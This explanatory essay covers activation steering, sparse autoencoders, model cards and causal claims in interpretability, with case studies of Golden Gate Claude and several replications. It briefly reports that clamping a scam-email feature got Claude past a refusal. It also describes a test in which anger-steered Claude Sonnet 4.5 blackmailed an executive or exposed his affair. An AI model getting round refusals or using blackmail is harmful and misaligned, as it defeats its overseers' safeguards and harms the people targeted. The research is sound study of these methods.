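# Releasing interpretability tools and steered models responsibly: documentation, evaluation limits and causal claims

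## Interpretability artefacts, model cards and the evidence for causal claims

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. Besides papers, its researchers publish things that other people can run, such as models with altered behaviour, files that identify parts of a model's internal activity, tools that describe that activity in words, and notebooks that demonstrate a method. An interpretability artefact is anything released so that others can inspect or alter a model's internal workings.

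Users of an interpretability artefact need to know its purpose, what its makers tested and what they left untested. They also need to know how well it supports causal claims, because a demonstration can work as promised and still support a weaker conclusion than the one published with it. Developers can document an artefact's purpose and testing in a model card, a short standard form that dates from 2018. To discuss causes, interpretability researchers have borrowed terms from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect.

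### Activations and steering

A language model extends a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model is a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. For each token, every layer receives a long list of numbers, computes with it and passes a revised list to the next layer. An activation is this list at a given layer for a given piece of text. The channel that carries the list from layer to layer is called the residual stream, and *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the layers as reading from it and writing to it. Activations change with every token, while the weights, which are the numbers set during training, stay the same.

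Steering means changing activations while the model runs in order to change its output. The usual operation is a single addition:

a' = a + c·v

Here a is the activation, v is the steering vector (a direction in the space of activations) and c is the steering coefficient, which sets the strength. The later layers use a' instead of a, and the weights don't change.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) is associated with talk of coffee, and a sentence about a meeting produces the activation (2, 1). With c = 5, the steered activation is (2 + 5 × 0.6, 1 + 5 × 0.8) = (5, 5). We can measure how much "coffee" an activation contains by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in v and adding the results. The sentence's score is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 before steering and 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7 after.

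Researchers often find the steering vector v by averaging the activations on texts that show the wanted quality and subtracting the average on texts that lack it. The vector can be reused, but *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that its effect can vary with context, because it depends on the activation the vector is added to and on what the later layers compute.

Clamping, unlike addition, sets every token's coffee score to the same fixed value, whatever it was before. A second sentence, which already mentions espresso, has the activation (4, 7) and a coffee score of 8. Adding 5·v raises every token's score by 5, so this one rises to 13. Clamping to 7 lowers it to 7 and raises the meeting sentence's score from 2 to 7.

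### Sparse autoencoders and automatic labels

In the example somebody picked the coffee direction in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions from the activations themselves, without anyone naming the concepts first. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model of the AI company Anthropic, and give the two steps as equations. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

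fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

where x is the model's activation, eᵢ and bᵢ are learned numbers for feature i, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation as a weighted sum of directions:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training penalises both the gap between x and x̂ and the total activity of the features, so most features stay at zero on any given token. In two dimensions, a dictionary might hold the coffee direction (0.6, 0.8), along with (1, 0) and (0, 1). An SAE could write the activation (4.1, 4) as 5 parts of the coffee direction, 1 part of (1, 0) and none of (0, 1). That gives (4, 4) and leaves an error of (0.1, 0).

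Reconstruction errors are substantial in practice. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

This matters for steering because a tool that simply swaps in the reconstruction throws the unexplained part away. The paper's later edition, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), has an appendix on how the team avoided that. They computed the error x − x̂, set one feature to the chosen value, decoded, and added the error back. Writing α for the chosen value, the algebra collapses to

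x' = x + (α − fᵢ)·dᵢ

which is ordinary steering with a coefficient that adjusts itself to each token. Where the feature is silent, as it is on most text, clamping to α and adding α·dᵢ come to the same thing. Not every tool restores the error. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, pass the decoded vector straight on, so that in their set-up even a steering strength of zero changes the activation a little. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) takes a third route and uses the SAE only as a source of directions, which it then adds like any other steering vector.

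Papers also measure steering strength in different units. Templeton and colleagues use multiples of a feature's highest activation over the SAE's training data. They typically tried values from −10 to 10, and at around 100 times the maximum the model usually broke down, for instance by repeating one token endlessly. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) uses the same unit but steers by addition instead of clamping. Arad and colleagues scale by the strongest feature activation on the current prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp to raw values between 100 and 575. Users cannot apply a recommended "coefficient of 5" unless the release names the unit.

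Training produces a feature as a numbered direction, without a name. To label it automatically, researchers collect texts on which it is strongly active and ask a language model what they have in common. The label can then be checked. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score about 1,000 activations for each of four features, from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations fitted the labels very well and weak ones less so. They found it harder to check whether a feature is active on every text that its label describes.

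The team chose those four features because their meanings were straightforward. Results for a full dictionary are worse. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports scores for all 16,384 features of an SAE on a medical model, using F1, which combines the share of a label's hits that are right with the share of true cases it catches. Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and about 7,500 scored below 0.5, the level of random guessing. A user who searches such a dictionary by label cannot tell the two groups apart without seeing the scores.

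### Forms of release

A publisher who wants to share any of this has roughly four options, and they differ most in what the publisher can take back.

In a hosted demonstration, the model runs on the publisher's servers and users type to it through a web page. They see the model's behaviour but not its internals, unless the page offers controls. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with one feature turned up, was online for 24 hours in May 2024 with a warning that it was only a research demonstration. Access ended for everyone when Anthropic switched it off.

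A publisher can also release altered weights. Because c·v is a constant, a developer can store it in the model file as a bias term. Clamping does not reduce to a constant, so it needs the encoder and extra code at run time. Users can run a model with altered weights offline, train it further or build it into a product. Deleting the download page does not remove the copies they already have.

Files that contain a steering vector or an SAE can only be used with the model they belong to. With that model, they give users more freedom than the other forms, since users choose the feature, the strength and the text. Different projects can also reuse the same files. Arad and colleagues, Jørgensen and Hansen, and *Where Steering Signals Come From* all built on Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. A correction to such files would have to reach every project that uses them.

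A demonstration notebook is a runnable document of code, text and output that shows a method working on chosen examples. Users can rerun it, swap in their own examples and copy the code. The publisher can fix the hosted version, but will find it much harder to correct conclusions that readers have already drawn from it.

Only the hosted demonstration, then, comes with an off switch. For the rest, whatever users ought to know has to travel with the file.

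### The model card

The usual format for that is the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it after researchers had discovered systematic errors in commercial systems only once they were in use, such as face recognition that failed on darker-skinned women. The proposed card is one to two pages long and has nine fields. The paper includes two completed examples, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

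| Field | What it asks for | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence, contact | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018, version 1, convolutional network |
| Intended use | Main uses and users; uses out of scope | Cartoon smiles, finding smiling photos; unsuitable for judging emotion |
| Factors | Groups, instruments and surroundings that may affect performance, and which of them the card covers | Gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lighting; results for gender and age only |
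| Metrics | Measures, decision thresholds, treatment of uncertainty | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | Datasets, reasons for choosing them, preprocessing | Test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The same, or at least the spread across groups | Training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | "Smiling" verdicts wrong far more often for older men |
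| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, effects on human life, mitigations, risks, fraught uses | Public figures only; no new information inferred |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the tests, further work | No data on race or skin type; gender only as male or not male |

Mitchell and colleagues mainly proposed that model cards report performance separately for each group, because an average can hide poor results for a group such as older men. They acknowledged that a card's usefulness depends on its writer's integrity. They doubted that any standard could soon prevent misleading cards, so they wanted outside audits as well. Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) note in *Interactive Model Cards* that developers often leave out unintended uses and the breakdown by group.

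Some model card fields, such as ethical considerations, apply to interpretability artefacts without trouble. By clamping a scam-email feature to ten times its maximum, Templeton and colleagues got Claude to write a scam email it would normally refuse to write, and the existing prompts about risks and fraught uses can cover this case. Other fields need more thought because they assume a single model that does a job for an end user.

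The model details section of a card has to cover both the tool and the model it reads, including the version and the layer, because an SAE's directions have no meaning elsewhere. Crisan and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem with a sentiment classifier that was technically three models: a general one, a compressed copy and a fine-tuned version. They were unsure how much about the earlier models belonged on the card. The question is more pressing for a steered model, because the base model's test results may no longer hold, and the tests have to be rerun to find out.

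The intended-use section of a model card should probably list conclusions as well as applications, because a researcher may want to use an SAE to argue that a model is safe or unsafe. Templeton and colleagues found that features for dangerous AI become active when someone asks Claude about itself, and they warned that this does not imply malicious goals. Such a warning belongs under out-of-scope uses.

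In a model card for an interpretability artefact, the factors section covers layers, coefficients, kinds of prompt, languages and individual features instead of groups of people. The training data section also covers the text used to train the SAE. For example, Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs without any conversations in the format Anthropic used to fine-tune Claude, which a user studying chat behaviour would want to know.

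Metrics are the hardest field of a model card to fill in for interpretability tools. A smile detector can be checked against what a photograph shows, but nobody has a true list of a model's concepts, and Templeton and colleagues call their training objective only a proxy for interpretability. Steering is somewhat easier to score. In AxBench, a benchmark that Jørgensen and Hansen use, a language model rates each steered reply from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it reads fluently. The ratings are combined so that a zero on any of them makes the total zero. A card that reported only the concept rating would give a high score to incoherent text that mentions the concept.

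### Association, intervention and counterfactual

None of the nine fields asks what a tool establishes about causes, and for an interpretability artefact that is often the main selling point. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort such claims with a ladder that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung does not license a claim on the next. (Papers in the field often use wording that suggests a higher rung than their experiments reached.)

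Suppose an SAE feature labelled "coffee" is active when a text mentions coffee and inactive otherwise. This association supports the claim that a researcher can use the feature to detect mentions of coffee. Automatic labels rest on this kind of evidence, however high their scores. Even a feature that responds reliably to coffee could in principle have no function in the model.

Next, a researcher raises the feature's activation, and the model starts to mention coffee in answers about tax returns. This intervention shows that changing the feature changes the output, for the prompts and strengths the researcher tried. Joshi and colleagues call the result a control handle. It does not show that the model relies on this feature when it talks about coffee without the intervention. Other features might produce that behaviour, and the feature's direction might also represent mornings or offices.

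Evidence of when a feature activates can differ in practice from evidence of how it affects the output. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on bugs in Python, C and Scheme code but not on a typo in English prose. They took this as evidence only that the feature responds to bugs, and tested its effect separately. When they clamped the feature on correct code, the model invented an error message. On two other prompts, they compared how active each feature was with how much the output changed when they removed it, and found a correlation of 0.12.

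Arad and colleagues looked for the same gap across whole models. They sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models and gave each feature two scores. The input score measures how well the tokens that activate the feature match the tokens its direction promotes, and the output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes those promoted tokens more likely. Features rarely scored high on both. One feature that activated on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A feature for hair scored 0 on input and 0.81 on output, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

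Jørgensen and Hansen, however, selected features on activation evidence alone, by matching them to the topic tags people had put on forum posts, and found that these features were surprisingly good at causing their topics. But *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) cites work finding that interpretability does not necessarily go with usefulness for steering. A careful label seems to make a matching effect more likely, but one still has to test for it by experiment.

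The counterfactual claim is that this particular answer, which recommended a café, would have been different without the coffee feature. Switching the feature off and asking again does not show whether that is true, because a language model normally picks each token partly by chance. Suppose "coffee" has a score of 2.0 and "tea" 1.5, and removing the feature lowers "coffee" to 1.2. If these are the only candidates, the model picks "tea" 38% of the time with the feature and 57% without it. This is a real intervention effect, but a rerun that yields "tea" without the feature might also have yielded "tea" with it.

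Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, separate the randomness of sampling from the model's computation. Drawing a token at random is mathematically equivalent to adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. Researchers can then hold the random numbers fixed and change only the feature. In an example where the feature raises the score of "coffee" from 1.2 to 2.0 and leaves "tea" at 1.5, the random numbers might be 0.1 for "coffee" and 0.4 for "tea". "Coffee" then wins 2.1 to 1.9 with the feature and loses 1.3 to 1.9 without it, so the feature changed the answer. If the random numbers were instead 0.9 and −0.2, "coffee" would win 2.9 to 1.3 with the feature and 2.1 to 1.3 without it, so the feature would not have changed the answer, even though its average effect is the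 same.

*Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes storing the random numbers used in sampling and replaying them after a change to the prompt. If nobody stored them, Ravfogel and colleagues' algorithm draws sets of numbers that fit the text the model wrote, which gives a range of possible alternatives instead of one. Both methods still depend on an assumption about how randomness enters generation, because two accounts of it can agree on the result of every intervention and disagree on what would have happened to a particular answer. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel version on the grounds that it is simple and has long been used in models of human choice, but they do not claim that the data rule out the others.

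## Golden Gate Claude: a one-day public demonstration and a test of its claims

Golden Gate Claude was a steered model that Anthropic put online for a day in May 2024, with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco turned up. TestingCatalog's *Introducing Golden Gate Claude* dates the announcement to 23 May, two days after Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The demonstration clearly worked, but it is less clear that it supported what Anthropic wrote about the technique. Two later studies, by Anthropic staff and by outside researchers, tested those claims.

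### What users saw

Users of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, turned the model on by clicking a bridge logo. In one of Anthropic's examples of what to expect, the model was asked how to spend $10 and suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. In others, it wrote a love story about a car that can't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day, and when asked what it imagined it looked like, it described the bridge.

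Simon Willison, a software developer, posted some longer samples on his blog. He asked for names for a pet pelican, and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate". When he asked for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, the ingredients included a box of "Golden Gate Bridge baked bricks" and a gallon of seawater, and the last step was to pour warm chocolate over the bridge and let it dry.

Anthropic announced the model as a research demonstration only and warned that it might behave in unexpected, even jarring, ways. It also put a notice in the chat window telling users not to expect "reasonable" responses. After about 24 hours, Anthropic switched the model off and added a note to the announcement.

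In the announcement, Anthropic also contrasted the method with asking a model to play a part, with a system prompt (hidden text added to every conversation) and with fine-tuning, and called it "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. Anthropic said the same technique could change the strength of features for dangerous code, crime or deception, and with further research might help make models safer.

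The intervention was precise in its location, since it changed one feature out of a dictionary of 34 million, but its effect was broad enough to change the model's answer to a request for a pretzel recipe. Read strictly, the announcement's "precise" refers only to the location. But Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet*, on the same research, describes using features to change "in a very precise way" how the model behaves, and the recipe is poor evidence for that.

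In a companion post, Anthropic also argued that because manipulating features changes behaviour, features causally shape what the model does rather than merely accompanying concepts in the text, and so are likely to be a "faithful part" of how it represents the world. The steering experiments support the causal claim for the features and prompts that Anthropic tried. The claim about representation concerns what the model does when nobody is steering it, so how well the experiments support it depends on the details of the clamp.

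### How Anthropic clamped the feature

The label on the bridge feature fit it well. Templeton and colleagues found that almost all the texts that activated it most strongly referred to the bridge, while other landmarks and similar bridges activated it more weakly. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text. When they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several other languages, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature in each language.

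To steer the model, the researchers clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed activation at every token, including those in the user's question. The model then began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. In a milder example, they clamped a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum, and the model's advice on getting to a grocery store down the street then included walking across a bridge.

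Templeton and colleagues report that values this high were normal, since interesting results typically required going beyond anything they had observed in the SAE's training data. They suspect that related features usually rise together, so raising one alone requires a stronger clamp. The phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" does activate several features at once, including one for the word "bridge" in many languages and one for famous landmarks such as Machu Picchu. A clamp at ten times the maximum therefore puts the model in a state that ordinary text seems never to produce, and its replies in that state are weak evidence about how it normally handles bridges.

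Successful steering also doesn't show that the SAE's features match the units the model itself uses to represent concepts. Templeton and colleagues took seven cases where steering with a feature had worked and built an alternative vector for each from one or two example texts. In two cases the alternative steered about as well. In the other five only the feature worked, but they warn that with more examples the simple vectors might match or beat it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that single neurons, which need no dictionary, steer open-weight models about as well as trained methods do. If several kinds of direction can all move the output towards a topic, success with one of them doesn't show which, if any, is the model's own unit.

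### What Anthropic left out, and the case for a short demonstration

The announcement gave neither the layer nor the strength of the steering. The paper reports that the SAE worked on the middle layer, but it doesn't give the layer's number because Anthropic keeps the size of the model secret. The paper also includes the example at ten times the maximum, but Anthropic did not state whether the public version used the same setting. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* that the team had expected the middle layer to be the most fruitful but did not say whether they had checked.

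There were no test results either. Anthropic wrote that replies to "most queries" would start to mention the bridge, which is the nearest thing to a success rate. It published no failure rate, no figure for how many replies stopped making sense, no measure of how much worse the model had become at ordinary tasks, and nothing on whether it still refused harmful requests. The last omission is not a quibble, given that the team had got past a refusal by clamping a different feature. (*The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an open reproduction on a Llama model, did come with scores.)

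For a one-day demonstration on a harmless subject, I think most of this is defensible, or at least the usual reasons for demanding a full model card are weak. People had to click a logo to get the steered model, and it was so obviously odd from the first reply that they were unlikely to rely on it. They could not choose another feature, increase the strength or download the model, and Anthropic could end the demonstration at any time. The public also chose the prompts, which is an advantage over a paper whose authors pick their own examples. Willison's pretzel example, for instance, tested the claim of "precise" steering better than anything in the announcement did.

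Anthropic could have given some of the missing details in a short paragraph, though: the steering layer, the steering strength and the share of a few hundred ordinary prompts that led the model to mention the bridge. Its claims are still online, but the model is not, so a reader who doubts the word "surgical" has only screenshots to go on. The notice in the chat window covered the model's strange replies but not the conclusions that Anthropic drew from them.

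### The cautions in *Scaling Monosemanticity*

The paper's claims are much more cautious than the announcement's. Templeton and colleagues say their work shows only that many features seem plausibly useful for safety, not that any actually are. When they clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, the model alternated between racist rants and expressing disgust at them. They add that this doesn't mean the model would write such things in normal operation, since they were forcing it to do something it had been trained to resist. They also call one of their best examples somewhat cherry-picked. In that example, features for Kobe Bryant, Los Angeles and California all contribute to the answer "Sacramento".

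"Scaling Monosemanticity" also warns that its dictionary of features is incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest sparse autoencoder. Failing to find a dangerous concept in such a dictionary therefore doesn't show that the model lacks it.

Near the end, they acknowledge that they might be fooling themselves if the SAE groups fine-grained concepts in a misleading way or if a feature's effects differ from what its activations suggest. They had seen no evidence of either problem, but five months later their colleagues had evidence of the second.

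### Anthropic's test of 29 features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), by Esin Durmus and colleagues, measured the effects of steering instead of relying on single examples. The team steered each of 29 features from the same model, most of them related to social bias or politics, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. At every strength they ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research.

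Accuracy held up between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that. The range was similar for all 29 features, which surprised the team. Durmus and colleagues' *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (2024) gives an example of this decline, in which the model was asked to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question while a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" was steered. At 0, the model produced completions with both "he" and "she". At 5, it used "she" and added a remark about nursing as a historically female field. At 12, it rambled about men in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence.

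Golden Gate Claude may have been steered well outside the safe range. Durmus and colleagues describe steering as adding a constant, but they refer readers to the earlier paper for the details of their method, so their steering factor is presumably also a multiple of the feature's maximum. If so, the published bridge example, at 10 times the maximum, is at twice the upper limit of the safe range. The bridge feature was not among the 29 they tested, so nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the clamp reduced the model's general ability.

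Inside the safe range, the team tested for effects on bias using BBQ, a benchmark that measures how far a model's answers rely on nine kinds of stereotypes, such as those about age, religion and disability. Raising the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, even though the feature doesn't necessarily activate on text about age.

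On the political questions, a feature labelled "pro-life, anti-abortion" raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, as one would expect. More surprisingly, it also raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for the idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers changed them by only 3.9%. A user who searched the dictionary by label for a feature to change the model's answers on immigration would have picked the less effective of the two.

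Part of the trouble is that an automatic label names only a feature's topic, so users can't tell from it which way steering will move the output. "Gender bias awareness" sounds like a remedy for bias, but turning it up made the bias score worse. Durmus and colleagues suggest the steered model may have dwelt on gender so much that the benchmark counted its answers as more biased.

Two features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, did behave as a user might hope, tending to lower bias scores in all nine categories. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature cut the age bias score by 17% and the overall score by about 3%, with no loss of accuracy on BBQ. The neutrality feature may have reduced accuracy slightly.

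These numbers have limits, most of which the team lists. All the tests were multiple-choice. The team estimated each answer from ten samples, which makes small effects hard to see, and tested only 29 of millions of features. They also steered the model while it processed the question, not just while it answered, so it may sometimes have misread the question.

A small comparison by Durmus and colleagues weakens the distinction that the May 2024 announcement drew between steering and prompting. They gave the unsteered model written instructions to hold various views on abortion, then measured its answers on immigration. The anti-immigration share ranged from 16.3% to 51.45%, depending on the instruction, which shows that prompts also affect neighbouring topics. The team judged the two methods comparable in how well they hit their target. These results are somewhat reassuring about steering,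 but they leave little reason to call it precise and prompting crude. The team concluded that developers would need careful evaluations before deploying a feature-steered model.

### The replication on Llama 3.1

Outsiders could not repeat any of this on Claude 3 Sonnet, because Anthropic does not share the model's internals. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to do so on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They used Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs with one dictionary of 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers. An OpenAI language model had written the feature labels. The comparison assumes, as they state, that different models learn similar features.

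Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic results. A layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. They wrote sentences for each of the four levels of Anthropic's relevance scale, and the feature's activation rose with each level. Steering also worked. The unsteered model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but with a coefficient of 2 it wrote about coffee. With a coefficient of −2, it ended a sentence about a Brazilian crop that Swedes have at breakfast with "100% natural" instead of coffee. More abstract features, for regret and hypothetical statements, also did roughly what their labels suggested.

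They then looked for failures and found them easily. A layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee" is active on both "coffeeshop" and "coffin". When they steered it to −20 and gave the model a sentence about five people at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" where it had previously written "coffin". So the feature seems to track the letters "coff", and steering it affects whichever word starts with them. A feature labelled as being about Morocco responded to "morsel" and "morals". Turning it up changed "Algeria" to "Morocco" in one text, which looks like a success, but filled a description of someone's day with the word "morning" in another.

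The Morocco example shows that a wrong label can pass a steering test. The label would have passed if the only prompt had been the one about a country in North Africa. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* makes a similar point about an experiment in which researchers removed gender-related features from a biased classifier and took the improvement as a sign that SAEs are useful in practice. The post argues that the task was so simple that features for particular words would have been enough.

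A third feature, in layer 18, was labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It was active on exposure to loud noise and new ideas, but also on a photographer's exposure settings. Steered at −10, the model dropped its advice about protective glasses from a text on chemical experiments and replaced "exposure" with "way a picture looks" in a text on photography. Ronge and colleagues leave open whether the feature combines several concepts, the label is bad, or the steering failed.

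Labels were no better at distinguishing neighbouring features. The team found more than 150 features across the model that mention coffee, including three that shared the label "references to coffee" but behaved differently. For each of the five coffee features in layer 18, they chose ten terms that fit its label, such as "Latte art" for café culture, and measured all five features on all the terms. By the reported totals, the matching feature was the most active one for only two of the five sets of terms. The feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" responded to "cup of poison" but not to the word "coffee" by itself.

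### Layer, strength and the meaning of a good score

The results depended heavily on the layer and strength of steering. Ronge and colleagues found that steering early layers tended to produce chaotic output, steering late layers did little, and steering middle layers worked best, though they judged this by reading outputs and did not measure it. Their finding mildly supports Anthropic's choice of layer.

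Steering strength was harder to get right. With a tennis feature set to 1, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only at 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at 5 but "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6, and by 8 the grammar had begun to deteriorate. A feature for pigeons changed a hummingbird into an American robin at 2, 5 and 10, but never into a pigeon. Something similar can happen in much larger models. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which moderate steering towards anger made the model more likely to blackmail an executive over an affair. Strong steering made it reveal the affair to the whole company instead, so it lost its leverage.

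Ronge and colleagues therefore object to Anthropic's range of −5 to 5. They suggest that ability scores may have stayed stable in that range because the features had little impact in the first place. Stable scores show that steering has not broken the model, but not that it has had the effect described by the feature's label, since a feature with no effect at all would also leave the scores unchanged.

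This criticism is right about the ability tests but goes too far if applied to the whole study, because Durmus and colleagues also measured bias and political answers within that range, and some of those results changed a great deal. The objection fits the immigration feature, with its 3.9%, much better. There is also evidence that steering can reduce ability for reasons unrelated to the feature's meaning. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an experiment on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, in which benchmark scores fell by similar amounts when the researchers steered an unrelated feature. A developer who publishes a safe range should therefore report the effect on the target at the same strengths, and preferably the result for an unrelated feature.

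### How much weight the replication can bear

Like Anthropic, Ronge and colleagues chose their examples, and they admit that they lacked the resources for a representative sample. They argue that a method meant for safety-critical use should not have failures this easy to find. That is a fair answer to a general promise, but it gives no failure rate, so a user of Llama Scope still can't tell whether one label in three is misleading or one in thirty.

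Each printed output is a single sample of 70 tokens, drawn with some randomness and a fixed seed. The seed lets others reproduce the text, but it doesn't show how often the result would recur with other seeds. The output may have changed from baseball to soccer because the tennis feature has an odd effect at low strength, or because a slight change in the probabilities altered one random draw. Running the prompt a hundred times with different seeds would have helped distinguish these explanations.

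The model and its dictionaries are small. Anthropic's largest SAE, with 34 million features, had about a thousand times as many as one Llama Scope dictionary, and Templeton and colleagues saw one San Francisco feature in their smallest SAE split into eleven in the largest. A bigger dictionary might well have separate features for coffee and coffins. It would not necessarily fix the labels, since Durmus and colleagues found the age and immigration effects using the 34-million-feature SAE.

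The hardest problem for any comparison is the steering coefficient, which Ronge and colleagues describe in two ways. In the main text, the steered value is the feature's normal activation plus that activation multiplied by the coefficient. In the appendix, the coefficient multiplies the feature's vector directly. For a feature with activation f and direction d, a coefficient c would then add either

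c·f·d or c·d

to the model's activation. If the feature is silent, f is zero and the first version changes nothing, whatever the coefficient. "My favorite drink is" doesn't mention coffee, so the coffee feature was probably silent or nearly so, and yet a coefficient of 2 changed the answer. The appendix is therefore more likely to describe what they did.

In that case their numbers are in different units from Anthropic's. If a feature's highest activation is 8, a strength of 5 would mean a value of 40 in *Scaling Monosemanticity* and an addition of 5 in the replication. Ronge and colleagues report a qualitatively similar range of useful strengths, but a coffee feature that breaks down at 8 on their scale neither confirms nor contradicts a limit of 5 on Anthropic's. The coffin result doesn't depend on the units, because the feature responds to the word without steering.

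## The Eiffel Tower Llama: a steered model released with its test results

Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude without test results, and nobody outside the company could produce any. In November 2025 David Louapre of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, built a similar model from public parts and measured how well it worked. He steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version of the model that Ronge and colleagues used, toward talking about the Eiffel Tower. His article, *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, gives enough of the settings and scores for readers to check his conclusions and calculate a failure rate that he did not report.

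### Finding a feature and a strength

Louapre looked for features on Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse SAE features and steer models with them. The available SAEs covered seven of the model's 32 layers, and he found 19 features that were clearly about the Eiffel Tower. He began with layer 15 because researchers commonly expect middle-layer features to represent more abstract concepts. That layer had only one clear candidate, feature 21576.

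On Neuronpedia, the feature has the label "Eiffel Tower", which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote, and is active on 0.007% of tokens. The texts that activate it most strongly all mention the tower. But the output tokens that its direction promotes most, which include "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", are a poor match for the label. Louapre therefore had to steer with the feature to find out whether it would make the model talk about the tower.

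Louapre scaled the feature's direction to a length of 1 before multiplying it by the coefficient, so the coefficient equals the length of the vector he added. An activation's length is the square root of the sum of its squared values, and in this model it is typically roughly equal to the layer's number, or about 15 in layer 15. He assumed that the added vector should be no longer than the activation, so he searched only coefficients between 0 and about 15.

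He took his prompts from AlpacaEval, a public set of about 800 instructions like those people give to chatbots, and split them at random into one half for tuning and one for the final test. In the first sweep, the model answered 50 prompts at each coefficient. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, then rated each answer for concept, instruction following and fluency, the three AxBench criteria.

Below a steering coefficient of 5, the model behaved almost as it did without steering. Between 5 and 10, the concept score rose while the instruction-following and fluency scores fell, most abruptly at around 7 to 9. Above 10, the concept score fell too, because the model produced strings such as "E E E E E". The best overall result came at 8.5, with average scores of about 0.75 for the concept, 1.5 for instruction following and 1.0 for fluency.

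The workable range also depended on the prompt. When Louapre asked the model who it was, a coefficient of 8 made it pretend to be a large metal structure and 11 produced repetitive gibberish. When he asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect beyond a vague hint of French food, and the tower appeared clearly at 11. No single coefficient suits both questions, so a card that recommends one should also give the range and how much the results vary between prompts.

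The choice of 8.5 is less exact than it looks. Louapre gives a formula for how far apart two groups of answers must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread):

d = 1.96 × 2/√N

N is the total number of answers in the two groups. For two groups of 400, d is 0.14, and for two groups of 50, as in the sweep, it is 0.39. A sweep of this size can find the workable range but can hardly distinguish 8.5 from 8 or 9.

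The highest recorded activation for this feature is 4.77, so a coefficient of 8.5 is about 1.8 times the maximum, the unit Anthropic uses. Anthropic's usual 5 to 10 times the maximum would mean coefficients of 24 to 48, but Louapre found that anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish. He could not explain the difference. One possible reason is that a feature's maximum can be large or small relative to the model's activations. Here it is about a third of the length of a typical activation, and a feature whose maximum was a much smaller share could tolerate a larger multiple. If that is right, a card should compare the steering strength with the size of the model's activations as well as with the feature's maximum.

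### The test on 400 prompts

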